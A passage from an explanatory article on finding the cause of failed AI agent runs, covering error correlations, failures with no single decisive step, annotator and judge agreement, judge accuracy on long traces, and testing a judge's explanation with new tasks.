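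Another result from the same study shows why it is risky to treat these correlations as causal. GPT-5 found incorrect tool calls in 45.2% of successful runs but only 31.6% of failed ones, which doesn't mean that incorrect calls help. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors from which the agent could recover. The link with state tracking also didn't appear on AssistantBench, although only two runs succeeded there. Known faults affect 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so some runs may have been wrongly recorded as failures.

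Poor state tracking is still a plausible cause. A developer could test this by having the harness give the agent an accurate summary of the relevant records before each step, with everything else unchanged. If the success rate rose, poor tracking would be a likely cause of at least some failures, although the summary might also help in other ways.

### When no single step is to blame

The most serious objection to looking for the decisive error is that a failed run may not have one. A judge required to name one step will name one even then. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, no single mistake was the turning point and the failure built up gradually. Runs with two independent errors pose the same problem. Correcting only one error still leaves a failed run, as in *ToolRobustBench*'s repair test, so neither is decisive under the formal definition unless correcting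 one also corrects the other.

Annotators agree more on which step went wrong than on what kind of error it was. In Traverse, two people usually chose the same first mistake, so doubtful labels can't explain most of the judges' errors there. When two language models sorted the mistakes by type, their agreement was low for 88 detailed categories (a kappa of 0.30) and higher for ten broad families (0.66). Rahman and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from the broad families.

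Judges get worse as traces get longer. In Who&When, their accuracy at finding the step with the decisive error fell almost to zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps. Newer models and span-by-span judging can probably handle longer runs, but Traverse suggests there is still a limit. A judge can also do poorly because the trace lacks the necessary evidence, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and a better judge wouldn't help with that.

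An unreliable judge may still be useful across many runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three methods tested by Zhang, Yin and colleagues correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, even though they usually picked the wrong step. A developer could reasonably start with that agent, provided the judge doesn't simply pick it whenever it appears.

The judge's answer for a single run is best treated as a hypothesis. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that tests such explanations with new tasks that an agent can run. If a file is missing at the end of a run, for example, the agent may never have tried to write it, or the write may have failed, and each needs a different fix. A developer could test the judge's explanation of step 3 of the Mill Lane trace in the same way, by writing several more requests that require changing an order's address. If the agent keeps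 changing the customer's profile instead, the two functions probably need clearer descriptions, but if it never does so again, rewriting the descriptions is unlikely to help much.
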